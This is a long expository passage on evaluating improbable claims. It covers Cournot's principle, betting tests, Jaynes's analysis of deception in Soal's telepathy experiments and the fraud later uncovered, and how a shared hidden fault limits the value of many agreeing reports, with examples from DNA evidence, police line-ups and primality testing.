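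The proof doesn't require an exact threshold, which is an advantage over Borel's scale. Galvan needs only to assume that two mutually exclusive events are never both practically certain. He leaves open whether one model could apply to two distinguishable experiments, and whether some experiments have no model. He also acknowledges that requiring the condition for every n is an idealization, since no real trials are perfectly independent.

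The lottery still fits his definition awkwardly. Each combination is practically certain not to come up, yet one of them must. Practical certainty therefore applies to one chosen event at a time. The definition also depends on repetition, so it can't be used for a claim about something that happens only once.

### Bets in place of small probabilities

Shafer proposes testing models by betting against them. A forecaster states probabilities and has to sell bets at the corresponding prices. If he gives heads a probability of 1/2, for example, a ticket that pays one unit on heads costs half a unit. A sceptic starts with one unit, chooses each bet before seeing the outcome, and never risks more than he has. If he multiplies his money by a large factor, he has discredited the forecaster. The bets can be imaginary, since only the factor matters.

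Jean Ville, a French mathematician, connected such bets with small probabilities in 1939. Shafer (2007), in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*, gives his result, now known as Ville's inequality. If the forecaster's probabilities are right and the sceptic starts with one unit, then

> the probability that his capital ever reaches K is at most 1/K

The inequality holds because the bets are fair. Each bet leaves the sceptic's expected capital unchanged, so it is always 1. If he stops as soon as he reaches K, his expected capital is still 1. Since his capital is never negative, this expectation is at least K times the probability that he reaches K, so that probability can't exceed 1/K. Ville also proved a converse. For any event with a probability of ε or less, there is a betting strategy that turns one unit into at least 1/ε if the event happens.

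Take the 1,200 coin flips with 720 heads, and suppose the forecaster says that the coin is fair. The sceptic bets a fifth of his money on heads every time, so a head multiplies his capital by 1.2 and a tail multiplies it by 0.8. He ends with

> 1.2^720 × 0.8^480 ≈ 3 × 10^10

units. If the coin were fair, the chance of ever becoming that rich with this strategy would be at most one in 30 billion.

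A direct calculation gives stronger evidence against the forecaster. The probability of 720 or more heads in 1,200 flips of a fair coin is about 2 × 10^-12, less than a tenth of the bound from the inequality. But the inequality holds whenever the sceptic stops, so he doesn't have to decide beforehand how many flips to watch, and he can't cheat by waiting for a lucky streak.

His final capital is also the likelihood ratio for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time against a fair one, because 0.6 ÷ 0.5 is 1.2 and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 is 0.8. The bet therefore depends on a rival hypothesis, which Cournot's principle seemed to make unnecessary. If the sceptic had bet on tails, he would have lost almost everything and the forecaster would have passed the test. A sceptic who doesn't know which way the coin leans can put half a unit on each strategy and still end with about half as much as he would have by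 betting only on heads. Shafer recommends this kind of averaging for ruling out several extreme events at once.

Betting handles the lottery better than a threshold does. At fair prices, someone who bets one unit on a single combination and wins gets about 44 million units, which is a good reason to suspect the draw. Someone who spreads one unit over every combination is certain to win but gets back exactly one unit, which gives no reason to suspect the draw. If 44 million people each bet one unit on a different combination, one of them will become rich, but it would be a mistake to look only at that person's account. Shafer says an evaluation should consider the total capital used, which here comes back without any gain.

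In a 2026 article for the magazine *ERCIM News*, Shafer restates Cournot's principle as the rule that if a forecaster has consistently withstood a certain kind of betting strategy, one may predict that he will withstand a similar one in future. This makes the principle a form of induction from past experience, so it offers little help with a forecaster who has no record.

Shafer also declines to say how large a factor is enough. He says it depends partly on the reputations of the players, and that cautious betting based on expertise is more persuasive than careless betting based on magical thinking. A Bayesian would put much of that judgment into the prior. Someone who thinks a forecaster is 10^10 times more likely to be right than the sceptic's rival theory will not give up on the forecaster after the forecaster loses by a factor of 1,000.

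### Dropping hypotheses to save memory

A reasoner with limited memory can apply the same idea by deleting any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 10^-6, it has to store and update at most a million mutually exclusive hypotheses, even if it began with infinitely many.

The immediate error can be very small. If the deleted hypotheses have a total probability of d, and the reasoner rescales the rest to add up to 1, no probability changes by more than d. But many hypotheses with negligible probabilities can have a large total probability. With a threshold of 10^-6 for each hypothesis, the reasoner would delete all 44 million lottery combinations and be left with nothing. It is safer to rank the hypotheses by probability and delete the least probable first, until the deleted total reaches a fixed limit, such as 10^-6.

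This guarantee applies only to the reasoner's present beliefs. Suppose it thinks a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, gives the biased hypothesis a prior of 10^-6, and deletes it. None of its probabilities changes by more than one in a million. Then it sees 720 heads in 1,200 flips. If it had kept the biased hypothesis, it would now be almost certain that the coin is biased. Because only the fair hypothesis is left, it still gives that hypothesis a probability of 1.

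How much a reasoner loses by treating an improbable claim as impossible depends on how much evidence it could have received and used. A learner with ten belief states, watching the 60/40 coin from the previous section, can't overcome prior odds worse than 1,480 to 1 against a claim, so it loses nothing by deleting a claim at a million to one. A person with an ordinary memory would lose a great deal. For example, the prior probability that a stranger is called Mark Xu is about 10^-6, and someone who had deleted every name that improbable couldn't learn his name when he gave it. Borel's human threshold is therefore much too high for deleting hypotheses, though it may be low enough for deciding which accidents to worry about.

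A reasoner that has to delete hypotheses can still test the ones it keeps. If only the fair coin is left, Bayes' rule can't reveal a problem, but the reasoner can calculate how improbable 720 or more heads would be with a fair coin. It can also run an imaginary bet against its own forecasts, which requires storing only one number. Either test would show that something is wrong with the fair-coin model, but the reasoner would still have to work out which hypothesis to bring back and with what prior. Both tests would also give the same result if the coin were fair and someone had tampered with the record.

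## Allowing for a false report: Jaynes on telepathy experiments

A reasoner can suspect tampering only if tampering is among the explanations it considers. Jaynes used a telepathy experiment from the 1940s to show how much this matters. Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, had Gloria Stewart guess which of five picture cards another person was looking at. He and Frederick Bateman published the results in 1954. According to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, the psychologist Cyril Burt thought that no equally strict experiment had produced such striking evidence for telepathy.

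Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, did not witness the experiment and can confirm only that a published book describes it. He therefore treats the report as his evidence and asks what could have produced it.

### Telepathy against chance

Mrs Stewart reportedly guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100, a success rate of 25.4%. Random guessing would get 7,420 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(37,100 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 77. Her score was therefore 25.8 standard deviations above chance.

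Suppose first that there are only two explanations. Either she was guessing, with a success rate of p = 0.2, or she had a telepathic ability that gave her the observed rate, f = 0.2536. Each correct guess is then 1.27 times as probable under telepathy, which adds 1.03 dB, and each wrong guess subtracts 0.30 dB. The correct guesses add about 9,710 dB in total and the wrong ones subtract about 8,350, leaving roughly 1,360 dB in favour of telepathy. Jaynes gets the same result from a formula. With n guesses,

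> likelihood ratio = e^(n × H), where H = f × ln(f ÷ p) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − f) ÷ (1 − p))

H, the relative entropy, is here the average evidence per guess, measured in natural logarithms. It is only 0.00845, but multiplying it by 37,100 guesses gives 313.6, and e^313.6 is about 10^136. Even with a prior of 10^-10, the posterior odds would be about 10^126 to 1 in favour of telepathy.

Many people would instead use the normal approximation, which replaces the exact distribution of scores with a bell curve. That gives a likelihood ratio of about e^333, which is too high by more than eight orders of magnitude, or about 85 dB. This error alone is almost enough to cancel a prior of −100 dB. The approximation is accurate within a standard deviation or two of the expected score, but not this far out. Jaynes warns that the widely used chi-squared test relies on the same approximation and so exaggerates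 the evidence for extraordinary claims.

The comparison also favours telepathy by setting her ability at exactly the rate she achieved. If every success rate between 20% and 100% were equally likely under telepathy, the likelihood ratio would be about 140 times smaller. That would reduce the evidence against chance by only 21 dB out of more than 1,300.

### Other ways to produce the same report

Jaynes then adds what he calls deception hypotheses, a name he uses whether or not anyone meant to deceive. They include mistakes in the records, a hidden mirror that let Mrs Stewart see the cards, the omission of days when she did badly, and invention of the data. He thinks a reader could list perhaps 100 that are not too far-fetched.

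Let T be the prior probability of telepathy and t the probability of the report if telepathy is the explanation. Let C and c be the same quantities for chance, and D1 and d1, D2 and d2 and so on for each deception hypothesis. Bayes' theorem then gives

> P(telepathy | report) = T × t ÷ (T × t + C × c + D1 × d1 + D2 × d2 + …)

Telepathy has a probability above one half only if T × t exceeds the sum of the other terms. The chance term is negligible here. If the report is equally probable under telepathy and under each deception, then t, d1, d2 and the rest are equal and cancel out. Telepathy's probability is then above one half only if its prior exceeds the combined prior of all the deceptions.

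If, for example, telepathy has a prior of 10^-10 and each of 100 deceptions has a prior of 10^-6, the deceptions together have a prior of 10^-4.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of exactly 9,410 hits | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.9999 | 3 × 10^-139 | 6 × 10^-133 |
| Deception | 10^-4 | 0.0048 | 0.999999 |
| Telepathy | 10^-10 | 0.0048 | 10^-6 |

The evidence has eliminated chance, but deception is still a million times more probable than telepathy, exactly as it was before the experiment.

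The equal figures of 0.0048 are an assumption. A deception hypothesis that gives the reported score a lower probability gains less support from the report. If someone inventing data were equally likely to write down any score from 0 to 37,100, the probability of exactly 9,410 would be about 180 times smaller than the figure in the table. Deception would still be more probable than telepathy, by more than 5,000 to 1.

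Some innocent explanations can be ruled out. Scott (1988), in *S.G. Soal*, says that Soal first collected over 120,000 guesses from many people and found nothing. He then compared the guesses with the cards just before and just after the intended ones, and found two people who scored above chance. Such a search makes lucky scores more likely, but even searching through a million scoring methods could account for only 60 dB of evidence.

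Leaving out bad results could have a much larger effect. Suppose a subject is purely guessing, and the experimenter records the guesses in columns of 25, as Soal did, but then discards every column with fewer than five hits. This would remove about 42% of the columns and leave a success rate of 25.4% in the rest, the same as Mrs Stewart's. Anyone who saw the column scores would notice that none was below five, but someone who saw only the total could not tell the selection from telepathy.

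Jaynes admits that his calculation is still naive, because it treats the guesses as independent. After a few hundred trials with more hits than chance predicts, a sensible observer would suspect some steady cause and expect the excess to continue. Allowing for this would change the numbers, but he says it wouldn't change the conclusion.

### Why more impressive data can increase suspicion

The same calculation applies to the woman who names random digits. In the table below, her claimed ability has a prior of 10^-10 and deception a prior of 10^-4. Either would produce a correct digit every time.

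| Correct digits in a row | Guessing | Deception | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 10^-10 |
| 2 | 99% | 1% | 10^-8 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 5 × 10^-7 |
| 6 | 1% | 99% | 10^-6 |
| 12 | 10^-8 | 99.9999% | 10^-6 |
| 100 | 10^-96 | 99.9999% | 10^-6 |

As guessing becomes less credible, the other two explanations gain probability in proportion to their priors, so deception gains a million times as much as ESP. Jaynes concludes that people who report sensational data defeat their own purpose, because the less likely the data would be from guessing alone, the more strongly readers will believe in deception.

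In the table, however, belief in the ability rises ten-thousandfold and then levels off, without ever falling. A more impressive report can be less convincing only if something else changes too. For example, a telepath who was right every time might be 1,000 times rarer than one who was right a quarter of the time, while a forger could write down either score with the same effort. The perfect score would then leave telepathy 1,000 times less probable, relative to forgery, than the lower score would.

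### A ceiling on the value of a report

The calculation can be generalized to any evidence channel. Suppose that, when the claim is false, the channel fails with probability s, and that a failed channel delivers this particular evidence with probability q. The failure may be accidental or due to spoofing. The evidence then has a probability of at least s × q even if the claim is false. Its probability if the claim is true can't be more than 1, so

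> effective likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (s × q)

With s = 10^-4 and q = 1, the ceiling is 10,000, or 40 dB. The probability of a claim with a prior of 10^-10 can't rise above about 10^-6, whether the nominal likelihood ratio is 10^12 or 10^136.

If the evidence is certain when the claim is true, and L is the nominal likelihood ratio, the exact value is

> effective likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ L + s × q)

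A nominal ratio of 100 gives an effective ratio of 99, so the chance of failure hardly matters. A nominal ratio of 10,000 is halved to 5,000. Beyond that, more data from the same channel adds almost nothing. To bring a claim with a prior of 10^-10 to even odds, the experimenter would have to reduce s × q to 10^-10 or less.

The ceiling can be high even when failures are common, as long as q is small. For the notebook of coin flips, s was 1% but q was only about one in a million, so the ceiling was about 80 dB.

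Courts face this problem with DNA evidence. A laboratory may say that a random person would match a sample with a probability of one in 90 billion, but it may also report a match by mistake. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA* *Evidence*, combine the two risks. If m is the probability of a random match and e is the probability that the laboratory reports a match when there is none, then

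> likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (m + e × (1 − m))

If e is one in 10,000, the likelihood ratio is about 10,000, and reducing m further has no noticeable effect. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Presentation of DNA evidence* records the suggestion that match probabilities are irrelevant, or unfairly prejudicial, when they are far smaller than the chance of tampering or laboratory error. In this formula, e corresponds to s × q, so the cause of the error matters. Contamination with the suspect's own DNA would almost always produce a match to him, while contamination with a stranger's DNA almost never would.

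### Where the chance of failure comes from

The figure of 10^-4 for s was an illustration, and it is probably far too generous for telepathy experiments. Diaconis (1978), a statistician and professional magician, describes a performer, B.D., who had people name cards and then turn over cards from a red pack and a blue pack together. When the red three of hearts appeared, B.D. shouted "Fourteen", and the fourteenth card after it in the blue pack was also the three of hearts. Everyone would also have called it a success if both threes had appeared at the same time. Because many different outcomes would have seemed impressive, the chance of seeing an impressive one was much higher than the probability of the one that occurred.

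Diaconis had been in contact with more than a dozen paranormal experiments. Mayo's *Statistics and ESP research (Diaconis)* quotes him as saying that the confusing and erratic conditions he described were typical of every such test he had witnessed. He also warns that published records seldom reveal these problems, which tend to emerge only when skilled observers attend. A reader who put both s and q at one in ten on this evidence would have a ceiling of only 100, or 20 dB. However, the experiments he watched were mostly informal, and Soal's seemed much stricter.

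The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects to turning such knowledge into priors, and asks whose priors for the flaws a reader should use. She thinks an investigator learns more from direct checks, such as keeping the performer away from the film and seeing what happens. One commenter, Corey, replies that Jaynes's approach requires a plausibility for every explanation of the data, including each flaw, and that reasoning directly from known tricks approximates the full calculation.

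Mayo is right that a single low prior for ESP would leave out most of what critics know. But Jaynes's calculation has a separate term for each possible flaw in the experiment, and a direct check changes that term. If hits continue after someone removes every mirror from the room, the hypothesis that mirrors explain the hits predicts the data badly, so its term shrinks. The priors can't replace this check, but they show how many other explanations would remain.

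Another commenter suggests treating the flaws as an unknown bias in the score. Mrs Stewart scored 5.4 percentage points above chance, with a sampling error of about 0.2 points. A reader who thinks the experiment's design could have shifted the score by 5 points in either direction learns little about telepathy from her score. Testing another million cards would reduce the sampling error but not the possible 5-point bias.

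### Hume, Price and Laplace on testimony

David Hume stated a similar rule in his essay *Of Miracles* (1748). He argued that testimony can't establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. In terms of probability, the prior of the miracle must exceed the probability that the testimony would arise falsely. Jaynes's condition for telepathy is the same, with deception in place of false testimony.

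Richard Price, a minister and mathematician who had arranged the publication of Bayes's essay, replied to Hume in 1767. He pointed out that people rightly believe ordinary reports of events that were very improbable beforehand, such as a lottery result in a newspaper. Newspapers make mistakes far more often than any particular ticket wins, but people don't reject the report for that reason.

Two urn examples from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace help settle the disagreement. In the first, the urn holds 1,000 numbered tickets, and a witness says number 79 was drawn. In the second, it holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the witness says the white ball was drawn. The reported event has a prior probability of 1/1,000 in both cases. Suppose the witness is right nine times in ten.

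With the tickets, a false report could name any of 999 wrong numbers, so if the witness has no reason to prefer one, q is about 1/1,000. The report is then 90% likely to be true. With the balls, anyone who falsely reports the colour of a black ball must say "white", so q is 1. A true report of "white" has a probability of 1/1,000 × 9/10, and a false one has a probability of 999/1,000 × 1/10. The probability that the report is true is therefore 9/1,008, or less than 1%.

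Price is right that comparing the event's prior with the witness's general error rate gives the wrong answer for the tickets. Hume's maxim still holds if "falsehood" means falsely making this exact report. The probability that the witness falsely reports number 79 is only about 1/10,000. Miracles resemble the white ball more than the numbered ticket, because a witness who wants to impress people or is eager to believe is likely to report one.

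Hume also wrote as if uniform past experience amounted to a proof against miracles. If that means a prior of zero, it breaks Cromwell's rule. Price objected that no finite run of experience can make an exception impossible.

Jaynes credits Laplace with noticing that people who report miracles may reduce the belief they want to inspire, because their stories make error or lying very probable. Laplace added that the same stories often increase belief among the uneducated. Jaynes explains that educated people expect an effect to have a physical cause, so they give a miracle a lower prior, though he accepts that they may be wrong.

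### True reports that people did not believe

Meteorites are his example of such a mistake. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore. Witnesses were rare, and the idea seemed absurd to anyone who knew the laws of mechanics. In 1803 stones fell at L'Aigle in France, and the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot and others studied the fragments. Educated people, including Laplace, then changed their minds.

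The sceptics' mistake was mainly that they set their prior too low. The laws of mechanics allow stones to travel through space and hit the Earth, so they gave little reason to think a fall nearly impossible. It was reasonable to allow for mistaken witnesses, but that couldn't correct the prior. The fragments helped because scientists could examine them instead of relying only on what villagers said they had seen.

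Jaynes's second example comes from his own work with his student G. Larry Bretthorst, whose 1987 thesis applied Bayesian methods to finding the frequencies in signals that fade or change over time, such as those from nuclear magnetic resonance. The new methods distinguished nearby frequencies far better than the standard ones. Jaynes thinks other scientists would have believed a claim of a 50% improvement at once, but he and Bretthorst claimed an improvement of several orders of magnitude. Readers did not believe them at first, because they thought it more probable that the two were charlatans than that the claim was true.

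Jaynes and Bretthorst then published many worked analyses and gave away their programs, so that doubters could try the method on any data they liked. Suppose a reader gave a prior of one in 1,000 to the method being as good as claimed, and one in 100 to the claim being exaggerated or mistaken. If the same paper would have been published in either case, the odds after reading it are ten to one against the method. If a worthless method would pass the reader's own test only once in 1,000 attempts, and a good one would always pass, a successful test changes the odds to 100 to 1 in the method's favor. Another paper by them would have added much less evidence, because whatever was wrong with the first might also be wrong with the second.

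These examples show that honest people can fail to convince readers who reason correctly from what they know. They don't show how often this happens, because people remember only the cases in which the truth eventually came out.

### What happened to Soal's data

Soal had two star subjects, and the evidence of fraud differs between them. From 1941 to 1943 he tested Basil Shackleton, whose guesses tended to match the card that came next. Witnesses attended the sessions, and Soal's team posted handwritten copies of the completed score sheets to C. D. Broad, a philosopher at Cambridge. Donald West and Betty Markwick recall in *Dr Soal*, a Society for Psychical Research notice of a later investigation, that Soal seemed the model of a cautious scientist. A reader in the 1940s could therefore have had good reason to set s very low.

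Critics first suspected the wrong trick. In *Experimental Evidence for Extra-Sensory-Perception*, Hansel (1959) argued that features of the published results required a normal explanation. He proposed that the agent, the person looking at the cards, had secretly switched them. Scott says Soal showed that this could not explain all the results. Ruling out one deception should have lowered the combined prior probability of deception only slightly, because many others remained possible.

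Gretl Albert, who had served as an agent, provided a better lead. She said she had seen Soal changing ones into fours and fives on the score sheets. Soal had kept her report out of print by threatening to sue. In 1973 Scott and a colleague found statistical signs of such changes in three of the 40 sessions, including the one where Albert said she had seen them. The changes could account for all the apparent ESP in those three sessions.

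In her decisive 1978 study, Markwick worked from Broad's copies and found that Soal had reused runs of up to 25 target digits from one session to another. Some of the repeated runs had extra digits inserted, nearly all of which were hits. *The ESP Experiments of Soal* reports that the scores fall to chance without them.

This discovery could distinguish fraud from telepathy, which more hits could not do. Shackleton was right about a quarter of the time, so if he was telepathic, about a quarter of the inserted digits should have been hits. If Soal inserted them to match guesses he had already seen, nearly all of them should have been hits. Each hit among the inserted digits is therefore about 6 dB of evidence for fraud over telepathy. If the digits are independent, ten such hits would make fraud about as probable as telepathy for someone who had thought it a million times less probable.

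The inquiry into Mrs Stewart's results took another forty years. West and Markwick examined the surviving records and published their findings in 2018. According to the Psi Encyclopedia's summary, most of the score sheets and nearly all the guess sheets were altered copies that Soal had made later. Some of the witnesses' signatures were crude imitations, and Bateman said his own signature on one sheet was forged. On several copies of records from the 1940s, Soal had begun to write "50" for the year and then corrected it to "40".

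On the few original score sheets, Soal had changed many target digits, but those changes did not affect the total score. They hid the fact that his supposedly random targets repeated the same digit too seldom. Markwick noticed that some target digits that produced hits differed slightly in ink or alignment, and West could pick out such digits independently. She thinks Soal produced the high scores by swapping in false guess sheets during the sessions, with guesses arranged to match targets he had left easy to alter. This explanation is less direct, so the copying and forgery are much better established than the exact method of producing hits.

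Jaynes died in 1998, before the 2018 findings. He knew of earlier evidence against Soal's experiments, but he thought his calculation pointed strongly to deception even without it. His examples of possible deceptions included a trick by Mrs Stewart, but it was Soal who had cheated. Jaynes didn't need to identify the right deception, because his conclusion depended on the combined prior probability of all of them. The discovery of fraud doesn't show that 10^-6 was the right prior probability for telepathy, since someone who had put it at 1% would also have expected fraud.

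One part of the Stewart series shows no sign of alteration. In four sessions Stewart was in Antwerp while the agents were in London, and her scores were still far above chance. The guess sheets from these sessions appear to be genuine originals. But she posted them to Soal in envelopes that he took to Bateman apparently unopened. Soal could have steamed the envelopes open and then changed the pencilled codes on his own sheets to match her guesses. More guesses from Antwerp could not have made the evidence for telepathy stronger than the evidence that Soal had not opened the envelopes.

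## Many agreeing reports with one shared fault

Even evidence that nobody faked can have the same weakness as the Antwerp guess sheets, which all passed through Soal's hands. When one hidden fault affects every report, further reports soon stop adding evidence, and sometimes each new report that agrees makes the claim less probable.

### A pot that tests positive too often

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary Roman pot dug up in Britain, which is equally likely to have come from a British or an Italian workshop. A laboratory can test the pot for a trace element found in British clay. The test is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones, so each positive result adds 3.7 dB in favour of Britain.

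Now suppose that some workshops added large amounts of the element to their clay. Their pots make up 1% of all finds, and half of them are British. The test is positive for 90% of these contaminated pots, whatever their origin. After n positive results in a row,

> P(British) = (0.99 × 0.7^n + 0.01 × 0.9^n) ÷ (0.99 × (0.7^n + 0.3^n) + 0.02 × 0.9^n)

| Positives in a row | P(British) if no pots are contaminated | P(British) if 1% are contaminated | P(this pot is contaminated) |
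|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 69.6% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 95.4% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 90.0% | 20% |
| 20 | 99.999996% | 62.3% | 75% |

The probability of a British origin peaks at five positive tests and then falls towards one half. An uncontaminated Italian pot seldom tests positive five times, so an Italian pot with five positives is probably contaminated. Its sixth test has a 72.6% chance of being positive, compared with 70.7% for a British pot with the same record, so a sixth positive is weak evidence for an Italian origin.

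Mixed results can be more convincing than unanimous ones. If 14 of 20 tests are positive, the probability of a British origin is 99.8%, because an ordinary British pot gives about that many positives and a contaminated pot hardly ever gives so few.

Belief that the woman naming random digits had a real ability levelled off without falling, because her success was equally likely whether she had the ability or used a trick. Here, a run of positives is more likely under contamination than under a British origin, so it lowers belief in a British origin.

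### Unanimous witnesses and judges

Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to police line-ups, in which a witness tries to pick out the criminal from a row of people. Their error rates come from an experiment in which volunteers saw a simulated crime. When the culprit was in the line-up, 52% of the volunteers identified him. When he was absent, 80% picked somebody. If those volunteers chose at random among six people, an innocent suspect would be picked 13.3% of the time. One identification then provides 5.9 dB of evidence that the suspect is guilty.

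The hidden fault is a biased line-up, for example one in which only the suspect matches the description of the criminal. The model assumes that every witness in a biased line-up picks the suspect with a probability of 90%, whether or not he is guilty. With even prior odds, the probability of guilt is:

| Witnesses, all identifying the suspect | 1 in 100 line-ups biased | 1 in 10,000 line-ups biased |
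|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 88.0% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 58.5% | 97.7% |
| 13 | 51.9% | 90.0% |

If one line-up in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are less convincing than three.

The fall depends on the assumption that witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time. If they picked him only 52% of the time, as often as witnesses at a fair line-up pick a guilty man, the probability of guilt would rise to 99% and stay there. Real line-ups also vary in how biased they are, and the police may run a fair one for some witnesses and a biased one for others. On the other hand, the researchers suspect it is too optimistic to assume that fewer than 1% of line-ups are biased.

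Ancient Jewish law contained a rule that fits this model. The Sanhedrin, which had 23 judges in most capital cases, could convict with 13 to 22 votes but had to acquit if all 23 voted to convict. The Talmud's explanation is that the court must postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

The model of the court uses estimates from modern juries. A judge votes to convict a guilty defendant 75% of the time and an innocent one 14% of the time. In 1% of trials, some bias makes each judge vote to convict 95% of the time regardless of guilt. If half of all defendants are guilty, the probability of guilt is 99% after a vote of 20 to 3, 79% after 22 to 1, and 59% after a unanimous vote.

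In this model, nearly all wrongful convictions come from biased trials, and about 31% of biased trials end in a unanimous vote, so the rule prevents about three in ten wrongful convictions. It also frees fewer than one in 200 guilty defendants. The exact figures mean little, because the judges discussed cases with each other and the 95% is arbitrary. But the model shows that the rule could have been useful, even though it seems to reward the defendants with the most votes against them.

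### A prime number and a flipped bit

Cryptographic software must often check that a large number is prime, and an attacker may have supplied a composite (non-prime) one. The Rabin–Miller test does this in repeated rounds, each using a fresh random choice. A prime always passes, and a composite passes each round with a probability of at most 1/4. After 64 rounds, the chance of accepting a composite is at most 4^-64 = 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-39.

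This calculation assumes that the computer works. Gunn and colleagues found that changing a single bit in the machine code of a simpler prime-testing program would make it accept every odd number as prime. They assume that a Rabin–Miller program contains at least one such bit. According to data from Google, a memory module has about an 8% chance of an error in a year. For a 4-gigabyte module, that is a rate of about 10^-19 per bit per second. If the program stays in memory for a month, the chance that the critical bit has flipped is about 2.6 × 10^-13.

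If f is that chance and k is the number of rounds, then

> P(accepting a composite number) = 4^-k × (1 − f) + f

The result cannot be lower than f. After 21 rounds, the two terms are about equal, so the remaining 43 rounds hardly help. The researchers say the usual analysis understates the risk by a factor of about 2^80, or 10^24, though their figures give about 2^86.

Better memory can remove most of this risk. A parity bit is an extra bit that reveals any single flip, so an error goes undetected only if two bits flip between checks. With ten checks a second, the risk after a month falls to about 2^-108. Stronger error-correcting codes make the risk from flipped bits negligible even compared with 2^-128. But these figures don't cover the many other ways a computer can fail.

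### A DNA match worth a billion to one

A DNA laboratory may report that only one person in a billion would match a sample by chance. At face value, a match would provide 90 dB of evidence. But the laboratory's false-positive rate, e, limits the likelihood ratio to about 1/e, by the formula for DNA evidence in the previous section.

Proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse prepared samples, give a rough estimate of e. *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Bille, Coble and colleagues, 2022) reviewed tests from 2018 to 2021. Participants who did not report using probabilistic software, which calculates likelihood ratios for mixed DNA profiles, made six false positives in 53,016 comparisons, or about one in 8,800. Those who reported using it made none in 21,600. At the first group's rate, the second would have had about a 9% chance of making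 none, so this is only weak evidence that the software prevents errors.

Suppose the other evidence in a case gives odds of 1 to 1,000 that a man left a bloodstain, and a laboratory then reports a match. If the laboratory never made errors, the match would raise the odds that the blood is his to a million to one. If e is one in 8,800, the likelihood ratio is only about 8,800 (39 dB), and the odds rise to 8.8 to 1, a probability of 90%.

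The estimate of e is uncertain. The 53,016 comparisons include some in which the person had contributed DNA, so a false positive was impossible. If these were half the total, e would be about one in 4,400 and the probability would fall to 82%. NIST, the US standards institute, says that most proficiency tests use simple samples with plenty of DNA, which are easier to interpret than many samples from real crimes. But Bille and colleagues point out that some apparent errors were mistakes in filling in the form, and that a routine review would probably catch most of these in casework. They conclude that these tests are not a good measure of a whole system's reliability.

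Repeating a test may repeat the error. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of rape, although eleven witnesses said he was in another state at the time. The laboratory had failed to fully separate the victim's DNA from the rapist's and had mistaken the mixture for one man's profile. Another analyst who read the same result in the same way would also have matched it to Durham. New DNA tests cleared him, and he left prison in 1997.

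### A second channel or a thousand repeats

After five positive results, the odds that the pot is British are about 21 to 1. Suppose the laboratory can also test for a different element that no workshop added, and that this test is also wrong 30% of the time. One positive result from it multiplies the odds by 7/3, raising the probability of a British origin from 95.4% to 98.0%. A sixth positive from the first test would instead lower the probability slightly from 95.4%, and a thousand would bring it down to 50%.

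The same applies to a channel that rarely fails. Suppose the woman names her digits in a room where, one time in 10,000, a fault makes all her answers look correct. A thousand correct digits would be worth 10,000 dB if faults were impossible, but the chance of a fault limits them to 40 dB. If she instead names six digits there and six more in a second room with separate staff and equipment, each set has an effective likelihood ratio of about 9,900. If the two rooms fail independently, the ratios multiply to 98 million, or 80 dB, which is 40 dB more than the thousand digits from one room.

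But a second room wouldn't help if she carried a hidden earpiece from one to the other. Sources that look separate often share a possible fault, and even a small overlap can make their agreement much weaker evidence. In the DNA case, suppose a second laboratory tests another part of the stain and a fresh sample from the man, and also reports a match. If its errors are independent of the first laboratory's, the odds that the blood is his increase from 8.8:1 to about 72,000:1. If one error in ten happens before the two laboratories receive their samples, and so affects both, the odds increase to only about 88:1.

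Several people may also be reporting a single observation. In *A defense of Columbo*, D'Agostini (2010) emphasises that a reasoner should update on how a fact was learned as well as on the fact itself. In his example, one type of box contains only white balls, and another contains one white ball and twelve black ones. Drawing a white ball is 13 times as probable from the first type. If someone puts it back, shakes the box and draws white again, the combined likelihood ratio is 169. But if a hundred people report the colour of the first ball, the combined likelihood ratio of their reports can't exceed 13, because they all describe the same draw.

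### Looking for the fault

The way to check for a shared fault is to look for something that would be different if the fault were present. More positive results can't rule out contamination in the pot, because a contaminated pot would produce them too. But contaminated pots contain unusually large amounts of the element, so a chemist can detect contamination by measuring the amount. Suppose this measurement detects 99% of contaminated pots and never gives a false alarm. If the pot has tested positive 20 times and the chemist finds nothing unusual, the probability of a British origin rises from 62% to 98.5%. The measurement isn't direct evidence of where the pot came from, but it restores most of the value of the earlier results.

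Similar checks are possible in the other cases. The police can give people who never saw the crime a description of the criminal and ask them to pick him out of the line-up. If nearly all of them choose the suspect, the line-up is biased. A programmer can run the primality test on an odd number known to be composite. A faulty program that accepts every odd number would report it as prime.

DNA laboratories can compare crime samples with the profiles of people who might have contaminated them. *Forensic DNA elimination databases in Europe* explains that more sensitive methods also pick up more DNA from people unconnected with the crime, such as police officers and medical staff. *Toward a European standard for elimination DNA databases* describes a Norwegian study that compared the profiles of 51 police officers with samples from about 3,545 cases and found 16 instances of contamination that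 nobody had noticed. Such contamination would seldom match a particular suspect, so the study doesn't give a value for e, but it shows that faults can enter before a sample reaches the laboratory.

Sometimes reports agree on evidence that would be the same if the claim were false. In one of NIST's hypothetical cases, someone stabs a chef in a hotel kitchen and the police suspect a coworker. If the coworker often used the knife at work, his DNA would probably be on the handle whether or not he was the attacker. A hundred laboratories could confirm that the DNA is his without making him much more likely to be guilty.

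### When belief rises again

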